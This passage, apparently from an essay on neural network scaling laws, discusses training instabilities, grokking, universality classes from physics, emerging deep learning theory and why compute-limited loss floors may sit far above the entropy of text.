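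In training, the best-understood warning sign is the sharpness of the loss, which rises to a known threshold before the weights begin to oscillate. For grokking, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 how a small transformer performs modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. They used this to define measures that improved steadily while the score on new examples was still flat. But they first had to understand the finished network, so the method could not have warned them about an ability whose mechanism nobody knew. Still, their work suggests that internal measurements might reveal a coming break that does not show in the loss curve.

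The most ambitious idea comes from the physics of phase transitions. Near the temperature at which a liquid and its vapor become indistinguishable, the difference between their densities shrinks as a power law with an exponent of about 0.33. Certain magnets lose their magnetism with the same exponent, although the materials have almost nothing in common. These exponents depend only on a few general features, such as the number of dimensions, and systems that share those features form a universality class.

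If scaling exponents worked this way, a small exponent would be a property of a whole class of networks and data, and most engineering improvements would change only the constant in front. A limit derived for one member of the class would apply to all of them. Gundlach and colleagues' small experiments loosely fit this picture, since most changes to the transformer left the exponent about the same, while the LSTM seemed to have a different one. These results are far from showing that universality classes exist for the loss.

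*Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* measured exponents in random networks at the edge of chaos and found that they match ones known from physics, with fully connected and convolutional networks belonging to different universality classes. These exponents describe how differences between signals fade from layer to layer before training, but they do not predict how the loss falls as trained networks grow.

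Nikolaou and colleagues found that networks can improve at the same rate for different internal reasons, so a universality class would also require more than one exponent to match.

### What deep learning theory can predict

Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, and propose calling it "learning mechanics". Under certain conditions, theorists can already solve exactly how networks without activation functions train. For networks that stay close to their starting weights, they can accurately predict the error on new data. They can also choose a learning rate on a small model that remains nearly the best one for a much wider model.

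The theory also explains why training does not diverge at the edge of stability. When the weights swing across a steep valley in the loss, the swings on average push them towards wider parts of the valley. This lowers the sharpness and keeps it near the threshold. A model based on this effect closely reproduces the path of the weights in realistic networks when each step uses the whole training set. Theorists have not yet fully extended the model to the random batches and adaptive optimizers used in ordinary training.

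Simon and colleagues list ten open problems they expect the theory to solve within about a decade. There is still no general solvable model of networks that are nonlinear in both their weights and their inputs, and no adequate theory of the structure of natural data. Without these, it is hard to see how anyone could reliably predict scaling exponents in advance.

It is also an open problem what networks approach as they grow. Chaintron and colleagues proved that one class of residual networks approaches an infinite limit, and many theorists suspect that most practical networks are rough approximations of infinitely large ones, which Simon and colleagues call the discretization hypothesis. If it is right, the infinite network's loss is usually the lowest loss that increasing size can achieve with the data and training held fixed. The hypothesis would be wrong if being finite gave networks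 a general advantage they could not get any other way.

Most of this research aims to predict what a typical training run will do. That is the right aim for engineering, but such predictions do not rule out a better method. A principled limit on scaling needs a lower bound. The most relevant bound would be the lowest loss that any method could reach on natural text with a given amount of computation, but no theorem gives it. The entropy rate bounds the loss when computation is unlimited, and Stone's theorem limits what a learner can get from a given amount of data.

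The lowest loss achievable with limited computation could be much higher than the entropy. Suppose a secure random-number program uses a secret starting key of 256 binary digits to produce a text of a million binary digits. The key determines the whole text, so the entropy is less than 0.0002 nats per digit. But if the program is secure, no predictor with a feasible amount of computation can do noticeably better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.69 nats per digit. A scaling curve for such text would look flat at 0.69, although the true floor is close to zero.

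Even this example depends on an unproved assumption, because a proof that such programs are secure would also prove that P ≠ NP. Ordinary text is harder to analyze because it mixes passages that would take enormous computation to predict, such as the factors of large numbers, with many that a small model predicts almost perfectly. Nobody knows how much of the remaining loss is true randomness and how much is structure that takes a lot of computation to find.
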